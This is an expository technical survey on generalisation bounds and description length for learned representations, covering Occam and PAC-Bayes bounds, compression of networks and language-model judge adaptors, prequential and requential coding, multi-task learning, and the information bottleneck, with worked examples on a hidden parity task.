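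In the hidden parity task with 10,000 examples, g needs about 100 bits when its input is the raw bits, and the added term is 0.06. If φ computes 16 parities, including the right one, and was fixed before the sample was drawn, g needs only 4 bits and the added term falls to 0.017. If the learner instead worked out all 16 parities from the sample, L is about 1,604 bits and the added term is 0.24, much worse than the 0.06 without a representation.

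The bound would be false if it left out the length of a learned φ. For example, φ could store the sample with its labels and attach the correct label to each stored example, and g could copy that label. The training error would be zero and g would be a few bits long, so the formula would put the expected error at about 0.01. But on new examples, this predictor might do no better than a coin toss.

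If the learner uses the sample only to choose among k existing representations, L grows by the bits needed to record the choice rather than by the full length of φ. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to the settings of their own method in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, and note that recording a choice among a thousand takes only 10 bits.

The learner can also split the data. If 5,000 of the examples are enough to find the 16 parities, and the learner uses the other 5,000 to choose one, then φ is independent of the second half. L is 4 bits again, and with n = 5,000 the added term is 0.024 instead of 0.24.

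Lamb and colleagues point out that φ has to be independent of the sample but not of the sample's source. A network pretrained on millions of other photographs of dogs may encode a great deal about dogs without adding to L. But if the pretraining data contained the photographs in the sample, φ may have memorised their labels. The training error could then be low for that reason alone, and a bound that counts only g would no longer hold. To restore it, researchers would have to count φ in full, which is hopeless for a large network, or collect examples that cannot have been in the pretraining data.

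When a language model is trained on much of the public web, overlap between its training data and a benchmark is hard to rule out. Lamb and colleagues say only that they know of none for their base models and four public benchmarks. Their guarantees depend on there being no overlap.

A prompt is an extreme case of a short program on top of a fixed model. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, detect hate speech in online comments. They measured a prompt's length by the probability a language model assigns to it, so a more likely prompt counts as shorter. They also stated in that model's input that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech, which makes suitable prompts more likely and therefore shorter.

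A search for the prompt with the best bound produced "Is this hate speech?" Its training error was 0.131, its test error was 0.112, and its bound was 0.468 at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It had a lower training error, 0.087, but a higher test error, 0.141, and its bound was above 1. One would expect this from the theory, but it is a single comparison on one small task, with at most 160 examples behind each bound.

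### Distributions over predictors

PAC-Bayes theory extends the Occam bound from single predictors to probability distributions over them. Someone first fixes a distribution P over predictors, called the prior, without using the sample. After seeing the sample, the learner chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, and makes each prediction with a predictor drawn at random from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which David McAllester first proved. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

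expected error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor and P gives that predictor a probability of 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2. The result is then the Occam bound with a slightly larger last term.

Spreading Q over many settings reduces the number of bits needed. Suppose P is uniform over 2^20 settings of a network's weights, and 1,024 of them work equally well. Naming one of these settings takes 20 bits. A posterior Q that is uniform over all 1,024 takes only 10, because it does not specify which of them to use. But the guarantee then covers a predictor that draws its weights at random from Q, not any single network.

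### Compressing a network to bound its length

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down. At that length, the added term stays above 1 until there are more than 11 million examples. To get a useful bound, researchers have to find a much shorter description of a network that still performs well.

A common method has three steps. First, researchers let training change only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed rule computes all the weights. Next, they round each of these numbers to one of a few values (quantisation). Finally, they compress the result with a lossless compressor and count the bits in the file. Anything not derived from the sample, such as the network's architecture and the decompression program, belongs to the decoder and does not add to the count.

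Bazinet and colleagues trace this approach to Wenda Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 used code length to bound the error of image classifiers. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds by using a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity and by training networks in a small random subspace of their weights. In 2024, Lotfi's group extended the method to language models. The theorem requires a loss with an upper limit, but a language model's loss has none, because the model can give almost zero probability to the word that comes next. To cap the loss, they mixed a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

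### Bounds for language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues studied language models that judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. Companies use such judges to block or escalate harmful output. The researchers froze the weights of five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained only a small add-on, called an adaptor, for each of four sets of labelled examples. L includes everything derived from the labelled examples, but not the base model. The adaptor adjusts weights inside the base model instead of working on its output, but L is calculated the same way as for a downstream program g after a fixed φ.

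Their shortest adaptor, LoRA-GT, can use one trained number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, which makes 64 bits for a judge with 32 layers. An earlier version also stored a 16-bit scale factor for each layer, which added 512 bits. LoRA-GT shares one scale factor across all layers, so it needs 80 bits instead of 576, plus a small overhead for items such as the random seed. At 80 bits, the added term in the Occam bound is 0.19 for 792 examples and 0.01 for 300,567. Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat sharper inequality.

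The table shows the range across the five judges. LoRA is the standard adaptor, which stores far more numbers.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-GT: bound on error | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
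| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

The bounds on BeaverTails are close to the test errors. For the best judge, the bound is 0.169 and the test error is 0.162. LoRA, by contrast, has a vacuous bound in every case. Its descriptions on BeaverTails take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, too many for a non-vacuous bound even with 300,000 examples.

Yet LoRA has the lower test error for every judge on every benchmark. The comparison slightly favors LoRA, because the researchers report LoRA at its best test error and LoRA-GT at its best bound, but the gap is often several percentage points. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a predictor will do badly, since the theorem limits the error of short programs only.

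Lamb and colleagues also found that, in 39 of 40 cases, shorter types of adaptor had tighter bounds. They take this as insight into how the complexity of an adaptation shapes generalisation. But length is part of the formula for the bound, so much of this pattern would appear whether or not shorter adaptors generalise better. For one judge, they ran a more direct test, comparing adaptors chosen by their bound with adaptors chosen by their error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was 0.217 with the bound and 0.209 with the held-out data.

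More compression does not always improve the bound. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best bounds on average on the two small benchmarks, but 4 bits were better on the two large ones. With many examples, a few dozen extra bits barely loosen the bound, while coarse rounding still raises the training error.

Testing on held-out data also gives a bound, through Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor or a similar but tighter inequality, and this bound doesn't depend on program length. On the two small benchmarks, it became tighter than the compression bound once the researchers held out about 10% of the data. On Aegis, 1% was enough. The compression bound can use the same examples for both training and the guarantee, which is useful when labels are scarce.

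The guarantee covers one source of examples, here one model responding to a fixed mix of prompts with fixed settings. If any of these changes, someone has to label a new sample and compute the bound again.

### Requential coding

The more weights a network has, the more bits it takes to store them, even if the network has learned very little. An alternative is to describe the training data. If a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure, the receiver can rebuild the trained network from the data. A prequential code works this way, encoding each batch of data with the network trained on the batches already sent. However, it also has to describe every accidental detail of the data, most of which the network never learns.

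Researchers often subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network, and treat the remainder as the length of the network, although it is not the length of an actual code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) still shows that a difference of this kind is, on average, at least the description length of the trained parameters under a distribution induced by the training algorithm. A theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford then gives a bound on test error in terms of this description length.

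Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, construct an actual code that leaves out the accidental details. They compress a network called the student with the help of a second network, the teacher, which trains on real data. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student generates candidate batches of text from its own current predictions, using a random number generator whose seed the receiver knows.
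2. The sender picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate, and the receiver generates the same batch.
4. Sender and receiver each train their copy of the student on it.

If the teacher and the student agree, the first candidate is suitable and the message takes a few bits. If the student would produce a suitable batch only about once in a thousand tries, the candidate's number takes about 10 bits. On average, a message is only slightly longer than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between teacher and student. The student depends on the real data only through these messages, so their total length can serve as L, however many weights the student has.

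Sending a network this way would be impractically slow because the number of candidates doubles with every bit of divergence. But the bound requires only that a short code exists, so Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The exact code length depends on chance, but for a network of 100 million parameters, they estimate that it would stay within 1% of the reported figure with 99% probability.

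They use a bound for language models from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which does not require the words in a text to be independent of one another. It limits the average loss per token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let C be (L ln 2)/D plus a tiny term for the failure probability, where D is the number of training tokens, and let V be the number of different tokens. Then

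expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies and is never negative.

A bound computed from the stored weights cannot show that larger models generalise better. Compute-optimal training, a common recipe, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, C is then (4 × 0.693)/20, or 0.14, whatever the size of the model. With the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Qiu and colleagues use for web text, the formula adds at least 2 nats to the training loss, and this amount does not shrink as models grow.

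Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on web text and measured their code lengths using requential coding. Code length per parameter fell steadily with model size, except among the smallest models. At a fixed loss, larger models even had shorter total codes. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from 4-bit storage, even though the researchers favoured 4-bit storage by assuming that rounding the weights does no harm.

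They also trained character-level models on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. With 2 billion training tokens for every model, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 training tokens per parameter instead, the certified gap (the bound minus the training loss) fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model.

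If the trend continued, the gap would approach zero for very large models. This prediction extrapolates curves that Qiu and colleagues fitted to the five largest models on each dataset. The bound also assumes the short code, without explaining why training should lead a larger network to a solution with a shorter description.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew each time, and the bound was best after about one pass. This fits the familiar observation that models start to memorise data they see many times. The code can only grow, however, because it still includes what the student learned and later forgot.

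### From the compressed network back to the original

Requential coding gives a guarantee for the student, not for the teacher. Most compression bounds have the same limitation, because they apply to a modified network rather than the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that researchers usually have no control over how the two networks are related, so a tight bound for one need not be informative about the other.

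Bazinet and colleagues extend the bound from the compressed network to the original by measuring how often the two disagree. If the networks give different answers on 10% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. The original network's error is then at most the bound for the compressed network plus an upper limit on the disagreement.

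They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original network had a test error of 5.84%. The compressed network had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. Adding the disagreement gave a bound of 35.06% for the original, which is valid but six times its test error.

The compressed network is also weaker evidence for short programs than it looks. Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the training data, without counting the size of the result, and then compressed only an adaptor trained on the remaining data, which took about 30 bytes. Even after an extensive search, the adaptor that gave the best bound was so small that it barely improved on the pretrained network, if at all. Almost all of the performance came from φ, so the bound worked much like a test of φ on fresh data. When the researchers instead trained a network on a random part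 of the data and tested it on the rest, they got a tighter bound for the original, 17.36%.

Than and Phan divide the space of inputs into regions and bound the error from how the training examples are spread across them, without using compression. For a large image classifier with an error of 0.2 on the validation data, their bound was 0.3, and they obtained bounds below 1 for networks with up to 600 million parameters. The result depends heavily on how the regions are drawn. When Bazinet and colleagues applied a bound of this type to CIFAR-10, it came to 90.58%, about the error rate of random guessing. Still, Than and Phan's bound for the large classifier is a useful guarantee for a network for which nobody has found a short program.

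*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures the complexity of the representation instead of the program that follows it. It uses a second network to break down a language model's internal state into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper's bound grows with the number of features active anywhere in the data. For the small language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound became better than random guessing with about 50,000 samples.

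The language model and the dictionary were fixed before the researchers drew these samples, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor applies. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it would give a tighter bound, but argue that only their own bound links generalisation to the structure of the representation. This link is weak evidence that sparse representations generalise better, because they put the number of features into the formula themselves. To show that, they would have to compare the actual errors of models that differ in sparsity.

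## How many examples a good representation saves

Suppose a predictor makes no mistakes on its training sample. Solving its bound for the sample size n shows how many examples are enough to keep the expected error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Each bit of program length therefore costs 0.69/ε examples, or about 14 if ε is 0.05.

For the hidden parity task, with ε and δ both at 0.05 and constants ignored, the formula gives about 1,450 examples for the 100-bit program on the raw input and 116 for the 4-bit program that follows a φ with 16 ready-made parities. Even for a zero-bit program, chosen in advance, it takes 60 examples to confirm that the error is below 5%. If the best available program makes some mistakes on the sample, the square-root version of the bound applies, and keeping the generalisation gap below 0.05 takes ten times as many examples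 in each case.

### What the hidden parity really takes

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but parity needs far fewer. Each example without noise is a linear equation for whether the number of marked positions among the ones in the input is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds the 100 unknown marks once 100 of the equations are independent, which takes little more than 100 examples with random inputs.

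The formula gives a much higher number because it allows for wrong programs that fail on just over 5% of inputs, which can fit many examples. A wrong subset fails on half of all inputs, so each example rules it out with probability one half. After 105 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is below 2^100/2^105, or about 0.03. With the 16 parities from φ there are only 15 wrong choices, and 9 examples bring the expected number down to the same level. φ therefore saves 96 examples, one for each bit that moved from g to φ, while the formula gives a saving of about 1,330. No method could do much better on the raw input, because there are 100 marks to find and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit.

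The sample size also determines whether the raw bits are a better representation than a single feature that matches the parity in 90% of cases. With 90 examples, the feature is better because a learner using the raw bits still has to guess on almost every new input. With 105 examples, the learner can very likely predict the parity perfectly from the raw bits.

### Counting only the answers a method could return

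The formula counts every program of up to L bits as a possible mistake, although a given learning method may never return most of them. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, use this to improve an older theorem in which the sample size depends on the length of the rule r′ that the method returns. They replace this length with K(r′ | r), where r is the correct rule. The learner doesn't need to know r, which is used only in the proof. The proof counts the wrong rules that the method could return when r is correct. If all of them have short descriptions given r, there are few of them, so fewer examples are enough to rule them out.

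For example, suppose an alarm goes off when certain switches are on and certain others are off. The standard method for learning this rule starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example violates, so it never deletes a correct one. If there are 10,000 switches and the correct rule involves 9,900 of them, the returned rule can differ from it only on the other 100, where it may require "on", "off" or nothing. Given the correct rule, 100 log₂ 3, or about 158 bits, are enough to describe the returned rule. Without the correct rule, it would take up to 15,850 bits, so the new theorem reduces the sample size by a factor of about a hundred.

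Li and colleagues use this case to show that a more sophisticated method by David Haussler needs fewer examples than the standard one when the correct rule is short, but often not when the rule is long. Many had believed that it always needs fewer. They also apply the theorem to reading a genome by merging random fragments of 500 letters. It reduces the sample size about sevenfold if the merged string is at most about twice as long as necessary, as researchers widely believe.

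The theorem also has a converse for classes of rules in which correcting a rule on a single input, or combining three rules by majority vote, gives another rule in the class. If any method can learn such a class from examples, some method compresses in the sense of the theorem. One proves this by describing a learned rule using the few examples that produced it and the few that it gets wrong. Compression here is relative to the correct rule, so a learnable rule, such as the alarm rule with 9,900 conditions, need not be short.

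### Sharing the cost of a representation

If a learner has to find the 1,600-bit φ from the same examples, the formula gives about 22,300 examples for a single task, compared with 1,450 without φ. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations (COLT 1995)*, analysed what happens when many tasks share the cost. There are T tasks with m examples each, one φ for all of them, and a separate g for each. Up to a constant factor, a sufficient number of examples per task is

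m = a + b/T,

where a is the number needed to learn g when φ is already known, and b is the additional number needed to learn φ. Learning each task separately takes a + b.

The same pattern follows from program lengths. Write L_φ for the length of φ and L_g for the length of each downstream program. All the predictors together take L_φ + T·L_g bits and see mT examples. If their average error is above ε, they get every example right with probability at most e^(−εmT). Dividing the failure probability among the programs as before gives

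m ≥ ( (L_g + L_φ/T) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/T ) / ε.

Take the 120 tasks of saying whether two of the 16 parities differ, each of which needs about 100 bits on the raw input or 7 after φ. With ε and δ at 0.05, the formula gives:

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task, learning a shared φ | Examples per task, without φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,340 | 1,450 |
| 18 | 1,330 | 1,390 |
| 40 | 650 | 1,390 |
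| 120 | 280 | 1,390 |

Sharing a representation saves examples from the 18th task onwards. The guarantee covers the average error over all tasks, so the error on any one task may be higher.

Baxter measures the size of a class of functions by its capacity, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class. The theorem therefore applies to neural networks with continuous weights, where a grows with the number of weights in g and b with the number in φ. The table compares only the numbers of examples that are sufficient, but *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) also reports a matching lower bound on the examples per task for networks with yes-or-no features. For these networks, the number of examples needed per task therefore has the form a + b/T.

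The saving is large only if b is much larger than a. Baxter argues that this holds for face recognition, because people can recognise a face after seeing it once, which suggests that very little is left to learn once φ is in place. The inference is plausible for people, but it doesn't show that a particular network has such a φ.

A φ that works for the training tasks may still fail on a new one. To rule this out, Baxter's theorem requires on the order of b training tasks, or about a·b examples in total. After that, a new task needs only about a examples. Baxter calls the number of tasks very large and attributes this to the worst-case analysis.

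A small experiment supports this explanation. The inputs were blocks of one to four adjacent lit pixels on a ring of ten, and the tasks were the 14 non-trivial functions that depend on the size of the block but not on its position. In all three runs, networks needed fewer examples per task when they learned more tasks together. Even a φ learned from a single task worked fairly well for the others, because any one of the tasks forces φ to ignore position. Baxter describes a larger test in which a distance measure for images, learned from 400 Japanese characters, helped with 2,600 others.

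When several representations fit all the training tasks, *Learning Internal Representations* proposes searching in order of Kolmogorov complexity, simplest first. The thesis also explains that looking for the simplest predictor on one task cannot replace this search, because it ignores the information about φ in the other tasks and may not produce a φ that is useful for any other task.

Recent results have the same structure. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates Baxter's result as dividing the examples needed to learn φ among the tasks. In *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), sharing φ across K tasks divides the largest error term by √K, as much as having K times as many examples would. But the bound also gains a term that is small only if the tasks have a common structure. For instance, if an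 added task is based on an unrelated 17th parity, a program that sees only the first 16 parities can do no better than chance on it, however many examples it gets.

These results assume that the learner can find the best shared φ. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) describes finding it as a largely open problem even when φ is linear, and proposes an algorithm for that case.

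### Searching programs instead of circuits

The number of examples a learner needs also depends on the language in which it searches for short programs. The invariance theorem limits the difference in shortest program length between two languages to a constant, but only if both languages are universal. Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates, are not universal because they have no loops and each accepts inputs of only one length.

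*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares two learners that each return the shortest description fitting the sample. One searches Turing machine programs and the other searches circuits. The results for circuits also hold for simple neural networks that do not reuse their weights.

The main example from Pinon and colleagues is the parity of all k input bits. One short program with a loop computes it for any k, so the number of examples the program learner needs stays below a fixed limit as k grows. A circuit needs a connection to every input bit. With too few examples, the shortest circuit that fits them is too small to read all k bits, and a circuit that misses even one bit is right exactly half the time. They prove that the circuit learner needs more examples than the program learner, by a factor that grows almost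 in proportion to k.

This result holds for programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time is at most some fixed power of the input length. Without a time limit, the factor can grow as fast as 2^k/k, but the functions in that proof are extremely slow to compute. The program learner's guarantee is never worse than the circuit learner's by more than a constant factor, because a program can contain a circuit and a short interpreter for it.

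No one knows whether the factor for polynomial-time programs can grow faster than k. Pinon and colleagues prove that if it cannot, then P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The comparison leaves out the computation needed to search for the shortest program. It also excludes convolutional and recurrent networks, which reuse weights much as a loop reuses instructions, so the gap may be smaller for them. Still, it shows that the number of examples a representation saves depends on the learner. A φ that outputs the parity of all k bits saves the circuit learner more examples as k grows, but saves the program learner almost none.

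### Few bits in φ(x), or a simple rule for labelling it

Researchers use "compression" to mean two different properties of a representation. One is that φ(x) carries few bits of information about the input. The other is that a short program g maps φ(x) to the label.

The first property implies a limited form of the second. If φ has 16 possible outputs and each output determines the label, g can be a table with 16 entries, which takes about 16 bits to describe however irregular the labels are. With ε and δ at 0.05, about 280 examples are then enough. With 1,024 possible outputs, the number rises to about 14,300, and every further bit in φ(x) roughly doubles the number of examples.

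The reverse does not hold. The 16 hidden parities have 65,536 possible combinations, so learning a table with a label for each combination would take about 909,000 examples. A program that picks one of the parities takes only 4 bits, so learning it takes 116 examples. φ(x) carries much more information than the label requires, but the labelling is still very simple.

The information bottleneck is a method based on the first property. It looks for a φ that reveals as little as possible about the input X and as much as possible about the label Y, by minimising

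I(X; φ(X)) − β · I(Y; φ(X)),

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between the two aims. Naftali Tishby and colleagues suggested that deep networks do something similar during training and that this explains why they generalise. Tishby also conjectured that each bit removed from the input reduces the number of examples exponentially.

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, prove a version of the conjecture for a φ that does not depend on the training sample. Let H be the entropy of φ(x), which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record it. They show that

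n = (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to keep the generalisation gap below ε. The dependence on H is exponential, as Tishby expected, but ε appears in the exponent too. For an entropy of one bit and ε = 0.05, the formula gives more than 2^120 examples. If φ has only two possible outputs, a table needs about 88.

The difference arises because entropy is an average. Suppose φ(x) takes the same value 99% of the time and is otherwise one of more than 2^90 equally likely values. Its entropy is only about one bit, but if the labels of the rare values follow no pattern, a learner has to see a large share of those values before its error falls much below 0.5%. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that this obstacle is unavoidable. With an entropy of two bits and a target error of 1%, a learner can need as many as 2^100 examples.

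Their second objection applies to every network that learns its features from the training data. A φ that memorises the training labels is ideal by the bottleneck's criterion if the sample has equal numbers of both labels, even though it may be no better than guessing on new inputs. Its output on the sample carries one bit, which is all the information there is about the label. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that a small amount of information in φ(x) cannot by itself explain why deep networks generalise. Earlier bounds for the bottleneck avoid the problem only by requiring so many examples that nearly every possible input appears several times.

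*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) answers this objection with a bound that holds when φ and g learn from the same sample. It depends on two quantities:

- I(X; φ(X) | Y), the information that φ(x) keeps about the input beyond what the label already reveals.
- I(φ; S), the information that the trained φ contains about the training sample S.

The φ that memorises labels scores well on the first quantity but badly on the second, because it stores about one bit per training example. The reply is sound and gives the bottleneck a role in explaining generalisation, but it also implies that compressing φ(x) is not enough. The second quantity plays much the same role as the length of φ in the Occam bound, and it cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to write φ down. It is zero if φ comes entirely from independent data, as a pretrained model may.

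Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, argue that the mutual information between input and representation does not reflect how well a method generalises. They instead base their bounds on the description length of the labels or of the representations.

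## Measuring representation quality in practice

Researchers need a computable substitute for K to compare representations. Most practical measures use the learning curve of the downstream network, which shows how its loss on new examples falls as it trains on more data.

### Prequential coding

Suppose Alice and Bob again have the same inputs and only Alice has the labels. This time she sends no model. They start with identical copies of an untrained predictor and agree on the training procedure, including its random choices. For each example in turn:

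1. Both run the current predictor on the input, which gives a probability for every possible label.
2. Alice sends the correct label in a code based on these probabilities.
3. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical.

This is prequential coding, a name short for "predictive sequential". For N labels the message length is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

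where pᵢ is the predictor trained on the first i − 1 labels.

If the predictor gives the correct values of four yes-or-no labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, encoding them takes 1, 0.515, 0.152 and 0.074 bits, or 1.74 bits in all. Without a model, Alice would need 4 bits. Confident mistakes add many bits to the message. If the predictor had given the correct value of the third label a probability of 0.1, that label would have taken 3.32 bits and the whole message 4.91, more than the 4 bits needed to send the labels directly.

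At the end Bob has the labels and can train the final predictor himself, without Alice sending any weights. But he needed the learning procedure from the start. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the message length bounds the complexity of the data only after one adds the length of this procedure. If the procedure had the labels built in, Alice could send them in almost no bits. If the predictor works on φ(x), Bob also needs φ, and the message length doesn't include the length of φ either.

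A large pretrained model does not guarantee a short message. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples from the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which a player infers a secret code from feedback on guesses. GPT-4's message was longer than that of a baseline that only tracked how often each answer had occurred. A much smaller network trained on many Mastermind codes needed far fewer bits than GPT-4.

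Training a new network after every label would take too long. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) train one at only a few sample sizes, spaced further and further apart, and use each network to encode the whole next block of labels. This usually makes the message somewhat longer, because the network that encodes the later labels in a block has not been trained on the earlier ones.

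### From a learning curve to a program length

The message pays both for the predictor and for whatever the predictor cannot foresee in the labels. To separate the two, researchers subtract the bits that the same labels would take with the final predictor p_N:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

On a plot of the learning curve, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the final predictor in the four-label example gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, encoding the four labels with it takes 0.30 bits, which leaves an area of 1.44 bits.

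The area estimates the length of a program for the final predictor, given the inputs and the learning procedure. Describing a pair of objects takes as many bits as describing the first plus whatever the second adds. The prequential message conveys both the final predictor and the labels, so subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final predictor leaves an estimate of the predictor's length.

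In the hidden parity task, the estimate is exact. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to every subset of the 100 positions that still fits the examples. If the earlier labels already determine the next one, its loss is zero. Otherwise, half of the remaining subsets predict each answer, and the loss is one bit. Each one-bit label halves the number of remaining subsets, so exactly 100 such labels identify the right one. The final loss is zero and the area is 100 bits, the length of g. If φ computes 16 parities, the same kind of learner starts with 16 candidates and the area is 4 bits. If noise flips 10% of the labels and the learner allows for it, the curve levels off at 0.469 bits per label instead of zero, but the area above that level is still about 100 bits.

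For neural networks the estimate is rougher. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives two reasons:

- Both message lengths are upper bounds on the complexities they stand for, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. If the final network encodes the labels inefficiently, the subtraction removes too much and the network looks simpler than it is.
- The argument implies that a short program for the network exists, but not that it runs in a reasonable time.

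On the paper's datasets, the area was typically several times larger than the length from requential coding. But the two correlated well, and requential coding took two to ten times as long to run, so the paper recommends the area for rough rankings.

An experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows how much the area can differ from the length of the shortest program. The inputs were rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A network had to predict the row after 48 updates. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits, and their programs are all about equally short, but the areas differed greatly. The network learned rule 15 almost at once, so the area was small. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling as training went on, and the area was large. Under rule 30 the loss never fell, and the area was close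 to zero.

The area therefore reflects how much this network learned, so a rule that is too hard for it can give as small an area as a trivial rule. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) prove in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that random labels also give an area of about zero. A small area is evidence of a good representation only if the final loss is also low.

### Is the link to sample efficiency circular?

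Under this estimate, a predictor is simple if a network learns it from few examples, as Marty and colleagues say explicitly. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) call model complexity and sample efficiency "two sides of the same coin" in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. The third link of the chain, that simple predictors need few examples, then seems to be true by definition.

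The area between a learning curve and its final level limits the number of high-loss examples by arithmetic alone. Suppose the area is A bits and the curve never rises. Every example at which the loss is more than ε above its final level adds more than ε to the area, so there can be at most A/ε such examples. With an area of 100 bits and ε = 0.05 bits, there are at most 2,000. The Occam bound also gives a number of examples proportional to L/ε, but L is the length of a program in a code fixed before seeing any data. The theorem therefore connects program length and number of examples, which can be measured separately.

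The area under the learning curve does support the claim that fast learning implies a short description relative to the learner. If a learner finds a good predictor after n yes-or-no labels, anyone with the inputs and the learner can reconstruct the predictor from those n bits. But the argument depends on the converse, that a short description leads to fast learning, and the area cannot be evidence for that.

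A fair test has to measure length and learning speed separately. Marty and colleagues do this only in part. They measure areas for single features and use them to predict the sample size at which a network that sees all the features switches between them, with a correlation of 0.976. Another option is to measure length without a learning curve, for example by counting the bits in a compressed adaptor.

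### Five measures on one curve

Researchers have long judged representations by the accuracy of a probe, a small predictor trained on φ(x). But Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in 2018, and John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, found that accuracy separated trained language representations from random ones only if the probe was small or had little data. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed reporting the number of bits needed to send the labels given the representation, which Dani Yogatama and colleagues had already measured with prequential codes in 2019. By this measure, a probe that needs many examples scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

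Whitney and colleagues objected that this score depends on how many labels Alice sends. Let L(n) be a probe's average loss on new examples after training on n examples. They showed that the three common measures and their two new ones are each either a point on the curve of L(n) or an area bounded by it. Lower values are better for all five.

| Measure | Formula | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|
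| Validation loss | L(n) | Height at n examples |
| Mutual information | lim L(n) as n → ∞ | Height with unlimited data |
| Description length | Σ L(i) for i from 1 to n | Area under the curve up to n |
| Surplus description length | Σ max(0, L(i) − ε) for i from 1 to ∞ | Area above the target loss ε |
| ε-sample complexity | min { n : L(n) ≤ ε } | Number of examples at which the curve reaches ε |

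The second row holds because a sufficiently flexible probe with unlimited data reaches a loss of H(Y | φ(X)), the conditional entropy of the label given the representation. Mutual information is H(Y) minus this loss, so a lower loss means more information. Mutual information doesn't reflect how many examples or how much computation the probe needs, although a later variant counts only the information that a limited predictor can use.

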